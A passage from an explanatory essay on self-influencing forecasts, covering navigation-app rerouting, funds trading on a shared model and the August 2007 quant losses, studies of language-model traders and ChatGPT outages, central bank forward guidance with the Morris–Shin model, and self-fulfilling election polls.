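In the Italian simulations, traffic moved from small central streets onto large roads, the opposite of what happened in Leonia, so they can't settle the question. The simulated services also planned for typical conditions, whereas Leonia's problem arose when live data showed that a highway had become slow. Google's experiment doesn't test this kind of diversion either, because its algorithm favoured alternatives of a similar road type. In San Francisco, it moved some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280. The field evidence is therefore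 compatible with both a small citywide benefit from careful rerouting and serious harm to a few neighbourhoods from ordinary routing.

California has ordered a study of the local effects. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 2015, on 14 September 2026, according to El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*. The state's transport department must choose a pilot area and report by 1 January 2029 on how much traffic the apps move from state highways to local roads. It must also examine wear on those roads, crashes, and delays to emergency services.

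## Investors who trade on the same model

Investors who trade on the same model help each other at first, because every purchase raises the price of what the others already hold. They hurt each other only when they want to sell, whereas drivers who all follow the same route tip soon slow each other down.

### From a shared forecast to a forced sale

Suppose a hundred funds use the same model, which forecasts that a company's shares will rise by 10%, and each fund buys $10 million of them. The usual starting point for estimating what this does to the price is a formula from a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle:

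```
change in price  =  λ × (purchases − sales)
```

The factor λ (lambda) is how much each extra dollar of net buying moves the price. It is above zero because sellers worry that a large buyer knows something they don't, so they ask for a higher price.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1% per $100 million. One fund's purchase then raises the price by 0.1%, and all hundred together raise it by 10%. The forecast has come true, whether or not the company is worth more than before. A fund that checks the model's record will count the forecast as a success and may borrow money to buy more. A forecaster that uses market prices may also become more confident.

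If one fund later sells alone, the price falls by 0.1% during the sale, so the fund gets about 0.05% less than it hoped for and loses $5,000. If all hundred sell at once, the price falls by 10% and each fund loses about $500,000. These figures assume that the price change is proportional to the amount sold, but measurements of large real orders often fit the square root of order size better. In that case, selling together would make each fund's loss ten times as large, instead of a hundred times.

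Borrowing can force funds to sell. Suppose each fund bought its shares with $2 million of its own money and $8 million from a lender who allows it to hold at most five dollars of shares per dollar of capital. If bad news lowers the price by 1%, each fund loses $100,000. Its capital falls to $1.9 million, so it may hold only $9.5 million of shares. It has $9.9 million, so it must sell $400,000. One fund selling that much lowers the price by 0.004%, but a hundred funds sell $40 million and lower it by another 0.4%, which forces them to sell more.

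If s is the further fall that follows each 1% fall, the rounds add up to 1/(1 − s) times the first one. This is the same multiplier as for a self-fulfilling forecast, and here

```
s  =  λ × number of funds × size of each position × (leverage − 1)
```

where leverage is the value of the shares divided by the fund's own capital.

| Funds | Leverage | s | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
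| 1 | 5 | 0.004 | 1.004% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.7 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | continues until outsiders buy or the funds have much less to sell |

(The table leaves out how the funds' positions gradually shrink.) All of this can happen even if the forecast is right, since the first 1% can come from unrelated news. A fund that bought the same shares for its own reasons loses as much as the model's users.

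### August 2007

Something like this happened to computer-driven hedge funds in the week of 6 August 2007. The funds were "market-neutral", meaning they owned some shares and bet against an equal value of others, so that a move in the whole market would cancel out. On Tuesday and Wednesday they lost heavily while the American stock market rose. Newspapers soon reported losses for the month of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

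In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' books, so they tried to reconstruct the week by simulating a simple strategy of the same type on about 3,600 American shares. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better.

| Day | Return at ordinary leverage (2:1) | Return at 8:1 |
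|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, which Khandani and Lo thought realistic, the strategy lost over a quarter of its capital in three days and recovered most of the loss on the fourth. A manager who kept the same positions all week would have lost under 2%, but many had already cut theirs and missed the rebound.

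Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage debt. This pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the ones they had bet against, so those funds reached their own loss limits and sold too. The rebound is the best evidence for this, because prices would have had little reason to come back if the funds' forecasts had simply stopped working. Khandani and Lo's later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, dates the first wave of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August.

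The funds held similar shares because they had searched the same historical data, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial risk software. Competition had also reduced their profits. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and 0.13% in 2007. To earn in 2007 what it had earned in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1. The financial crisis of August 1998 had barely affected the same strategy.

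Khandani and Lo base their hypotheses on indirect evidence and call them tentative. Still, the hypotheses show why an accuracy record would have been a poor guide to the danger. Anyone estimating that danger would have needed to know how much the funds' holdings overlapped, how much the funds had borrowed and how easily they could sell.

### Imitation and a common model

Economists usually define herding as investors setting aside their private information to copy other people's trades. The managers of 2007 did not need to copy anyone to end up with similar portfolios. A common model likewise gives many people the same opinion, and they can act on it at the same moment without knowing about each other. Hiding everyone's trades would stop the copying but would not reduce the correlation caused by a common model.

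The best-known experiment on AI traders tests only imitation. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals, replacing the professionals with language models. Each trader gets an imperfect private signal about whether an asset has a high or low value, sees how earlier traders acted, and decides what to do. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if it follows the private signal. Across versions of the experiment, the four models made rational decisions 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their signal because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, and the professionals did so in about 20%. When the models ignored their signal, they traded against the trend.

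The models followed other people's trades too rarely, since those trades contain information and following them is sometimes profitable. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models followed the crowd more often where that was optimal, but still not often enough. Like people, the models also did badly when the usual colours were reversed, and very few of their decisions were rational if red stood for good news and green for bad.

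This is good evidence that language models imitate less than people do, at least in a simple game with models from 2024 and early 2025. Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when everyone uses the same model. In their experiment the private signals come from outside the models, whereas a fund that consults a chatbot gets its signal from the model itself. Suppose a signal is right 70% of the time. If a hundred traders follow independent signals, the majority is almost never wrong, but if they all follow the same signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time, even though each of them still counts as rational.

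Other laboratory markets give a less reassuring picture of AI traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models trading with one another expected recent price moves to continue and showed the disposition effect, the human habit of selling winning investments too soon and holding on to losing ones. Their trades also followed their expectations closely, so a change in their forecasts would reach the market with an uptake close to 100%. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that behaviour in markets of AI agents varied so much that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

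*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closest to testing a common model. In its simulated markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on exam questions. When the traders received misleading information, the models made the same mistakes at the same time, and the market's tracking error, which measures how poorly prices follow the asset's value, was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

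### The same advice for different clients

The similarity of a chatbot's investment advice matters as much as the behaviour of AI traders, because most people who consult a chatbot about investments are not running a trading algorithm. *One Size Fits None* (2026) compares the portfolios that language models recommend to clients in different situations. It uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of products two portfolios share divided by the number of distinct products across both. If two clients each get ten funds and five are the same, the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

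GPT-4o gave the most client-specific recommendations, and the newer GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar ones. Letting the GPT-5.4 models search the web made each portfolio better diversified but also more like other clients' portfolios, apparently because the searches turned up the same current products. A client who looked only at his own portfolio would see the better diversification but not the similarity.

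Models from different companies may not differ much either. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' measures of market sentiment, so together they are worth about 1.1 independent opinions. It also cites a survey in which 62% of investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% said the tools assisted their portfolio decisions. Even 22% of investors would be a very large audience, though an investor who asks a chatbot about a portfolio may not trade afterwards.

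### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from ChatGPT outages. An unexpected outage cuts off all users at once, so researchers can use it to estimate the total effect of having the model, including spillovers, but not the effect of the model giving a different answer.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), by the Lancaster University economist Xiaoxue He, examines 21 ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 shares during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same minutes on the previous five trading days. During outages, the volume traded by small investors fell by 5.6%. Shares also moved together less, with the strongest common movement explaining 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% in normal periods. Volatility fell by about 9%. The part common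 to the whole market fell by 27.5%, and the part specific to single firms fell by 12.1%.

These results fit the idea that ChatGPT gives small investors similar views. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by small investors predicted a further price fall within minutes and then a recovery over three to five days, which suggests they had overreacted. The pattern weakened during outages. It was also weaker for firms with a lot of recent news, perhaps because the model's answers vary more when it has more news to draw on.

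However, there was no such reversal after heavy buying. If ChatGPT led small investors to trade in the same direction, their orders should have been less lopsided without it, but the study found no significant change, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. The study has no records of what investors asked or who traded after asking. It also has only 21 independent events for movements of the whole market, so a few quiet afternoons could affect the result. But some users may have switched to another chatbot, in which case the true effect of AI advice is larger than the estimate.

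In an earlier study, a team at Singapore Management University found that total trading volume fell by roughly a tenth of its average level during ChatGPT outages, which supports the finding that investors trade on ChatGPT's answers. The team also found that prices were calmer during outages, but attributed this to a loss of informed trading rather than to less overreaction, since news moves prices less when fewer people can interpret it quickly. Both explanations could be partly right. The reversals after selling favour the view that ChatGPT adds overreaction, but they don't rule out that it also spreads real information.

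Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Even-Tov and colleagues, whose work Xiaoxue He's paper summarises, found that the ban made the holdings within each investor's portfolio more correlated and the portfolios more volatile. This finding concerns diversification within a portfolio, not similarity between investors. ChatGPT can increase both, as with the web searches of the GPT-5.4 models.

### Traders who bet against the crowd

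When many investors make the same trade, others can profit from it. A trader who knows that a hundred funds will buy a company's shares tomorrow can buy them today and sell to the funds at a higher price. If the funds' buying lifts the shares 10% above what the company is worth, anyone who bets against them earns about 10% when the price falls back. Rivals can do this without access to the model if they can recognise its users' orders, which is easier the more alike those users are. Once enough rivals do it, the price already reflects the forecast by the time the users trade, so the users earn nothing from the forecast and have less reason to keep following the model. Competition gradually reduced the profits of Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy over a long period, and Preseen's founder said much the same about his bets on Kalshi.

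Some users may also gain from a common tool because they use it differently. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% more a year than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund had no significant gain. It attributes the difference partly to the hedge funds' AI staff. A shared strategy can even steady the market. On an ordinary day, a fund that buys stocks that fell the day before is buying what others are selling, and Khandani and Lo think the growth of such funds may have helped reduce volatility before 2007.

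These are strong reasons to doubt that a shared forecast can keep a price far from a company's value for years, but they are weaker over a few days. In August 2007, a rival who bet on a rebound at Tuesday's close with 8:1 leverage would have lost 23% by Thursday evening, a day before the recovery. According to Khandani and Lo's later paper, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing their money that Wednesday. Competition had made the signal less valuable, and falling profits had led funds to borrow more, so competition probably made the eventual sell-off more severe.

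Investors who would otherwise bet against the crowd may also be using the model. Xiaoxue He reports that small investors traded against overnight price moves much more strongly during ChatGPT outages. If that is right, ChatGPT had led some of them to trade with the crowd instead.

### When a warning about an investment defeats itself

The direction of a forecast's effect can change over time. Suppose a widely trusted model warns that private equity, which invests in companies outside the stock market, will earn poor returns. Investors who believe the warning try to sell their stakes, and the value of those stakes falls, so at first the warning is self-fulfilling.

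But the warning also leaves private-equity firms with less money to invest. Suppose a firm has ten possible projects with expected returns of 20%, 18%, 16% and so on down to 2%. With enough money for all ten, it earns 11% on average. With money for only five, it picks the best ones and earns an average of 16%. By acting on the forecast of poor returns, investors have raised the returns on new investments and made the model look wrong.

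This can happen only if the warning changes how much money goes into new projects. If investors only sell existing shares to one another, the company has the same projects as before. The company must also be able to tell good projects from bad, since cutting a random half would leave the average at 11%. And most investors must not expect the rebound, or they would buy as soon as the warning drove prices down. After several episodes they would probably learn to expect it, and the effect would fade. The effect would also be hard to find in real data, because investors can rarely tell whether a young company's high return came from a good choice or from extra risk.

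An estimator therefore has to specify the outcome and the date before measuring a response slope. In this example, the slope is positive for next week's price of existing stakes and negative for the return on new investments over the next few years.

### What regulators say about common models

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, warned that firms could behave like a herd if too many of them used the same AI models and hardware (Insurance Journal, 2025). The FSB also said that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring such risks and had significant gaps in their data, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). The International Monetary Fund, among others, had already warned of herding in 2024.

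The Bank of England has given the most specific warnings in 2026. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information (reported in Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Committee member Jonathan Hall said the agents might collude or threaten market liquidity (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These are judgements about what could happen, and none includes an estimate of how much trading already depends on common models.

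The Bank of England has also warned about investors' bets on AI companies, as distinct from their use of AI. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted in July that hedge funds had borrowed much more to invest in shares, and Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quotes the Bank's concern about "correlated momentum-driven positions". AI shares fell that month, and the Bank later concluded that the unwinding of stretched positions had worsened the fall but that it had not spread to core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

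The FSB has concentrated on how each firm manages its own AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes the June draft of the FSB's 12 "sound practices", which cover governance by boards and senior managers and the stages of developing and using a system. A firm could follow all 12 and still hold the same shares as its competitors, because it can't see their positions. A supervisor with access to every firm's holdings and borrowing could add them up and calculate s for a crowded share before anyone had to sell.

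## Central banks as a single trusted forecaster

A central bank is the closest precedent for a single forecaster that a whole market follows, because everyone in the bond market knows that everyone else has read its latest statement. The hundred funds in the share example, by contrast, may not know that they all use the same model. Economists have spent decades measuring how far central bank announcements move the bond market.

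### Forecasts and promises about interest rates

A central bank directly controls only an overnight interest rate, which hardly any household or company pays. Mortgages and business loans depend on longer-term rates, which depend on where lenders expect the overnight rate to go. Suppose lenders expect it to be 0% this year and 2% next year. A two-year loan then costs about 1% a year. If the central bank persuades lenders that the rate will stay at 0% next year, the loan gets cheaper today, even though the central bank hasn't changed the overnight rate.

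Economists call such statements about future interest rates forward guidance. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) relied on it heavily after December 2008, when its rate was close to zero and it had little room to cut further. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) traces how the wording changed. The Fed first said it expected exceptionally low rates "for some time", then for "an extended period". In August 2011 it gave a date, mid-2013, and in January 2012 it moved the date to late 2014.

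Campbell and colleagues distinguish two ways to read such a statement, which a simple formula helps to separate:

```
interest rate  =  f(state of the economy)  +  deviation
```

f is the bank's usual way of responding to the economy. In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, the bank forecasts the economy and the interest rate that its usual response would produce. In Odyssean guidance, the bank promises to deviate from that response. The name refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

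The same words can have opposite effects depending on how companies interpret them. A company that takes "late 2014" as a forecast learns that the Fed expects almost three more weak years, and may put off building a factory. If it instead takes the date as a promise, it expects credit to stay cheap even after the economy recovers, and may build sooner. The response slope of investment could therefore have either sign.

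Promises also have a credibility problem. The benefit comes when people believe the promise and spend more. By the time the bank has to keep it, that benefit has passed, and the bank would rather raise rates to hold down inflation. If people foresee this, they ignore the promise. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper and was then head of the Chicago Fed, had proposed a conditional promise, under which the Fed would start raising rates once unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%.

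Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, conclude that following a fixed rule would have worked better than the Fed's actual guidance in the first years after the crisis. From late 2011, Odyssean guidance appears to have raised economic activity. D'Amico and King (2015) also estimate that credible guidance has large effects, and that these effects grow as the guidance extends further ahead.

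### Why people give a public forecast extra weight

People may follow a public forecast more closely than its accuracy justifies, even if they are all rational. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show this with a model in which each person wants both to be right and to match what others do. An investor, for example, cares about what a share is worth and what other investors will pay for it.

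Everyone sees a public forecast, y, of some unknown quantity, θ. Each person also has a private estimate, x. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The public forecast has precision α and each private estimate has precision β. The wish to match others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Each person's best action, a, is then

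```
a  =  (1 − r) × (best estimate of θ)  +  r × (expected average action)
```

Suppose everyone gives weight w to the public forecast and 1 − w to the private estimate. Private errors cancel across a large population, so the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ. If m is one person's best estimate of θ, that person chooses

```
m  =  (αy + βx) / (α + β)
a  =  (1 − r)m + r[wy + (1 − w)m]
   =  rwy + (1 − rw)m
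```

Since everyone faces the same problem, the total weight on y in this last line must again be w. The estimate m already contains y with weight α/(α + β), so

```
w  =  rw + (1 − rw) × α/(α + β)
w  =  α / (α + β(1 − r))
```

If nobody cares about matching others, w is α/(α + β), the weight justified by accuracy alone. With equal precisions, w is one-half in that case and two-thirds when r = 0.5.

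| Wish to match, r | Weight if the public forecast is as precise as a private estimate | Weight if it is a quarter as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

To see where the extra weight comes from, suppose a central bank forecasts 4% inflation, while a shopkeeper's own suppliers suggest 1%. If both are equally precise, her best estimate is 2.5%. Other shopkeepers have also seen the 4% forecast. She can't see their private information, so she has to assume that it points to 2.5% on average, and she expects their average estimate to be 3.25%. By the same reasoning, she expects them to put one another's average estimate at about 3.6%. Each further step brings the figure closer to 4%, because that is the only number she knows everyone has seen. With r = 0.5, she raises her prices by 3%.

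The weight w is also the response slope of the average action. If the bank's forecast is three points too high, the average shopkeeper's price rise is two points too high. It would be one and a half points too high if shopkeepers cared only about being right. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds, in a more general model, that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the whole economy more volatile.

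By contrast, each driver choosing between two roads wants to take the one the others don't. Morris and Shin show that people in this position rely too much on their private information. When the public forecast and private information are equally precise and the wish to differ has strength 0.5, the public forecast gets only 40% of the weight.

### When a better public forecast does harm

Making a public forecast more precise reduces its errors but also leads people to rely on it more. Morris and Shin measure the net effect by the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth, which is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. The table shows this average for r = 0.75 and β = 1.

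| Precision of the public forecast | Weight people give it | Average squared error | Error if people weighted by accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| no forecast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A poor public forecast can thus be worse than none. Many readers took this as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the harm requires very unlikely conditions. In the model, more precision increases the error only if

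```
α/β  <  (2r − 1)(1 − r)
```

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75, and is zero or negative when r is 0.5 or less. So the condition can hold only if the variance of the public forecast's error is more than eight times that of a private estimate. Svensson considers this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any individual does. A public forecast at least as precise as a private estimate is always better than none.

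Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that a forecast needs a precision above β(2r − 1) to be better than silence, and that this threshold approaches β when the wish to match is very strong. James and Lawler (2007) later found, in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, that Morris and Shin's case becomes considerably stronger if the bank also acts on the economy directly.

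Svensson's reply would apply to many uses of a forecasting model, because a good model is probably more precise than a typical user's hunch. But his reply concerns each person's error, whereas the shortage in the fuel example depends on the total. Morris and Shin also consider a planner who cares only about the average action of n people. The ideal weight on the public forecast is then α/(α + nβ), which is one in 100,001 for 100,000 drivers if the public forecast and each private estimate are equally precise. The drivers' private errors almost cancel, whereas an error in the public forecast affects them all. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic, since real private estimates often come from the same sources and so share errors. Even so, a forecast can reduce every individual's error and still make their total less accurate.

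### Measuring influence in half an hour

The weight w is hard to observe, but economists can measure how much prices move when a central bank makes an announcement. Comparing the economy before and after a rate change doesn't isolate the bank's influence, because central banks change rates in response to events. Statistical methods based on monthly data classify the sharp fall in US interest rates in September 2001 as a change in Fed policy, when it was a reaction to the terrorist attacks.

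An event study reduces this problem by looking at a very short period. Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, measure the change in interest rates from 10 minutes before a scheduled Fed announcement to 20 minutes after it. Prices at the start already reflect everything publicly known, and little other news arrives in half an hour, so the announcement probably caused the change. The measure uses futures contracts, whose prices depend on the interest rates traders expect over the next year, so it captures guidance about future rates as well as the day's decision.

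They found that a surprise that raised the one-year interest rate by one percentage point also raised two- and three-year real rates (rates minus expected inflation) by about a point, and the ten-year real rate by 0.44 points. Campbell and colleagues separate surprises about the current rate from surprises about its future path, and report that surprises about the path also raised companies' borrowing costs. The Fed can therefore change those costs by changing expectations alone.

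The estimate depends heavily on the length of the window. With a one-day window, the same surprise appeared to raise the interest rate expected five years ahead by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.70. When Nakamura and Steinsson used days without announcements to allow for ordinary daily movements, the interval widened to −1.23 to 0.33, because most of the apparent precision had come from treating unrelated news as the Fed's influence.

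However, event studies with short windows usually can't show that an announcement changed the economy, even when they show that it changed prices. A typical surprise is only about 0.05 points, which is too small for its effect on economic growth to be detected months later. Event studies also miss whatever people expected in advance, so a forecast that everyone sees coming can be influential without moving any price on the day.

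### What people learn from an announcement

Nakamura and Steinsson found that after a surprise rise of one percentage point in interest rates, professional forecasts of growth over the next year rose by about one percentage point, even though higher rates normally slow an economy. They suggest that forecasters take the rise as a sign that the Fed is more optimistic about the economy, and become more optimistic themselves. In their model, this "Fed information effect" accounts for about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates to the surprise.

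If Nakamura and Steinsson are right, the Fed has a large influence on beliefs, but it didn't necessarily cause all the growth that people came to expect. Much of the news would have come out later anyway. They argue that the proper comparison is with a world in which the economy is just as strong but people learn this later. The same applies to a model that forecasts a petrol shortage three days before the newspapers do. Its influence comes from what drivers do differently because they knew three days early.

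Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, think the forecasters learned very little about the economy from the Fed. An interest-rate surprise can come from any part of the formula above. The Fed may see the economy differently from investors, it may deviate from its usual response, or investors may have misjudged that response. Bauer and Swanson argue that investors underestimated how strongly the Fed responds to economic news.

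The growth forecasts come from a monthly survey, so news other than a Fed announcement can change them between surveys. Suppose a strong jobs report comes out early in the month. Forecasters raise their growth forecasts in response, and two weeks later the Fed, also responding to the report, raises rates by more than investors expected. The rate surprise then seems to have made forecasters more optimistic. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for jobs reports, share prices and other news, the estimated effect became negative, with a one-point surprise lowering growth forecasts by about 0.6 points.

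Bauer and Swanson also surveyed the forecasters, and 36 of the 52 firms in the panel replied. If the Fed unexpectedly raised its rate, 18 would lower their growth forecast, 13 would leave it unchanged, none would raise it, and five said it would depend on other things. People who sell forecasts may not like to admit that they follow someone else's, and Bauer and Swanson accept that overconfidence could have affected the answers. But share prices are consistent with the survey. Around the ten announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result, shares fell by about 8% for each percentage point of surprise, compared with 7% around the others. If the ten had conveyed good news about the economy, shares should have fallen less.

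The dispute isn't over. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues used direct measures of the Fed's private information and attributed the forecasters' odd reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. Ai and Hu (2025) have a new model of the information effect and say it fits how asset prices respond. Bauer and Swanson don't rule out a small effect, but they explain the monthly forecasts better. The jobs reports confound the comparison, as the late tankers do in the fuel model's records.

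### Reading one's own forecast in market prices

Central banks also learn from market prices, which combine what many investors know. This becomes circular when investors base their trades on the bank's own guidance. Morris and colleagues compare the bank to someone holding up a mirror to the economy, because the better it has been at shaping the market's beliefs, the more prices reflect only its own views.

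Suppose a central bank forecasts 4% inflation and investors' own information points to 2%. If investors give the bank's forecast a weight of two-thirds, bond prices will imply inflation of about 3.3%. If the bank treats that 3.3% as an independent opinion and averages it with its own forecast, it gets about 3.7%. Averaging its forecast with investors' own information would have given 3%.

A bank that knows how much weight investors give its forecast can subtract its own influence and recover the 2%, but this gets harder as the weight increases. At a weight of 0.95, bond prices imply 3.9%, and a 0.1-point error in reading them changes the estimate of investors' own information by 2 points.

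In 1997 Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford analysed the extreme case of a central bank that responds to private inflation forecasts so well that inflation always returns to its target. Every forecast would then equal the target and contain no information the bank could use to decide how to respond, so the policy would undermine itself. In 2018 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied similar reasoning to forward guidance, which can make market prices less informative for the bank that issues it.

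A central bank may do harm by repeating the market's view, even if it reads the market correctly. Morris and colleagues describe a bank with two clues about the economy, one of which contains an error that investors share. In one version of the example, combining the clues halves the error variance of the bank's forecast but raises the average squared error of people's actions to 0.39, from 0.35 when the bank publishes only the independent clue, because the combined forecast reinforces investors' existing mistake. Svensson objects that a smaller shared error in the bank's clue would be more realistic. If it is half as large, combining the clues reduces the average squared error of people's actions to 0.20. The case for ignoring the market therefore depends on how much of the market's error has entered the bank's view.

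### A forecaster that cannot set the rate

A central bank sets the interest rate that it forecasts. If the Fed says rates will stay near zero until late 2014, it can keep them there, and an investor who bets against it may lose money even if the Fed is wrong about the economy. A forecasting model can give only Delphic guidance, which is a forecast without a commitment, because it doesn't set rates. Markets respond to a Fed announcement partly because the Fed has this power, so their response overstates the influence of a forecaster with an equally good record but no such power.

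The Fed's forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation are a closer parallel, since the Fed influences these outcomes but can't set them. Bauer and Swanson asked firms whether they revised their own forecasts in response to the Fed's, and 24 of the 34 that answered said they did not. Four said they would move their growth forecast towards the Fed's if the difference was substantial. But these firms employ teams of economists, and someone with little private information has more reason to follow a public forecast. If that forecast is four times as precise as the person's own estimate, accuracy alone justifies giving it a weight of 0.8.

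The extra weight in Morris and Shin's model also depends on people knowing that others have seen the same number. Chatbot users get their answers in private, so they have less reason to add that weight unless they know that most people ask the same model.

Finally, the Fed can correct its mistakes. If its guidance leads to too much borrowing, it can raise interest rates. The operator of a forecasting model can publish a new forecast, but this won't reverse the petrol purchases drivers have already made.

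## Polls and forecasts published before elections

Like the operator of a forecasting model, a pollster can't set the outcome it forecasts or undo a mistake once people have voted. Elections show how ordinary people react to a forecast because each voter has one vote, whereas a few large funds can dominate a market.

### Forecasts that stay correct after voters react

Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that a self-consistent election forecast exists. In an invented example, Adams would beat Baker by 52% to 48% if nobody published a forecast. Each candidate has the loyal support of 40% of voters, and the other 20% lean towards whoever the forecast puts ahead. Adams's share rises by 1.5 points for each point her forecast is above 50%, and falls by 1.5 points for each point below. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 52% for Adams, she will get 55%.

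In the same kind of square as before, the curve for the voters' response is flat at 40%, climbs steeply, then flattens again at 60%. It crosses the diagonal at 40%, 46% and 60%. A forecast of any of these three values would come true, but Adams would win only if the forecast were 60%.

Simon showed that at least one correct forecast always leaves the winner unchanged. A forecast of an exact tie gives voters no leader to follow, so Adams still gets 52%, which is more than the forecast. Her share can't exceed a forecast of 100%, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere above 50%, where she wins. But *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes Simon's warning that other correct forecasts may elect the candidate who would otherwise have lost. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 40% for Adams,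 the result will match it, but Baker will have won only because the forecast was published.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made the same argument for market prices. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that their forecaster must also know how much people will believe the forecast. If Adams's voters reacted half as strongly, the response slope would be 0.75 instead of 1.5, and the only correct forecast would be 58%.

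The cosmologist John Barrow questioned the proof itself in a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education, objecting that Simon's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things like choices. Votes are discrete, but in an electorate of ten million, one vote moves the share by only 0.00001 percentage points. If voters differ in how large a lead it takes to sway them, the total changes almost smoothly as the forecast changes, and some forecast will be right to more decimal places than pollsters publish. The objection would matter more for a small group, such as a committee of nine. Jordan (1980) found a different limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. Even in a well-behaved economy, a correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

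As in the bridge example, there may be no correct forecast if the response to forecasts jumps suddenly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster can instead toss a coin to choose between 50% and a very slightly higher number. The event then happens 51% of the time after the 50% forecast and about 49% of the time after the higher one, so the forecasts are right on average.

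Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn such a mixture from experience, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed bounds. But cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many cases. A school that predicts which pupils need help may have enough cases, but most countries elect a president only every few years.

A correct forecast can still have a large error. The coin-tossing forecaster always publishes about 50% and has a mean squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecaster who publishes 100% makes the event happen 99% of the time and has an error of 0.01. Publishing 0% is just as accurate, and the event then happens 1% of the time. The most accurate forecasts in this example are those that nearly determine the outcome, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

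### Four reactions that can cancel out

In the Adams example, voters react only by joining the leader, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect. Voters may also back the trailing side (the underdog effect), stay at home because the result looks settled, or vote tactically for a second choice to keep out someone worse. Suppose 1,000 people would give 450 votes to Adams, 380 to Baker and 170 to a third candidate, Clark, and a poll then shows Adams ahead.

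| Reaction | Change in Adams's lead over Baker |
|---|---|
| 20 Baker supporters join the leader | +40 |
| 10 Adams supporters switch to the underdog | −20 |
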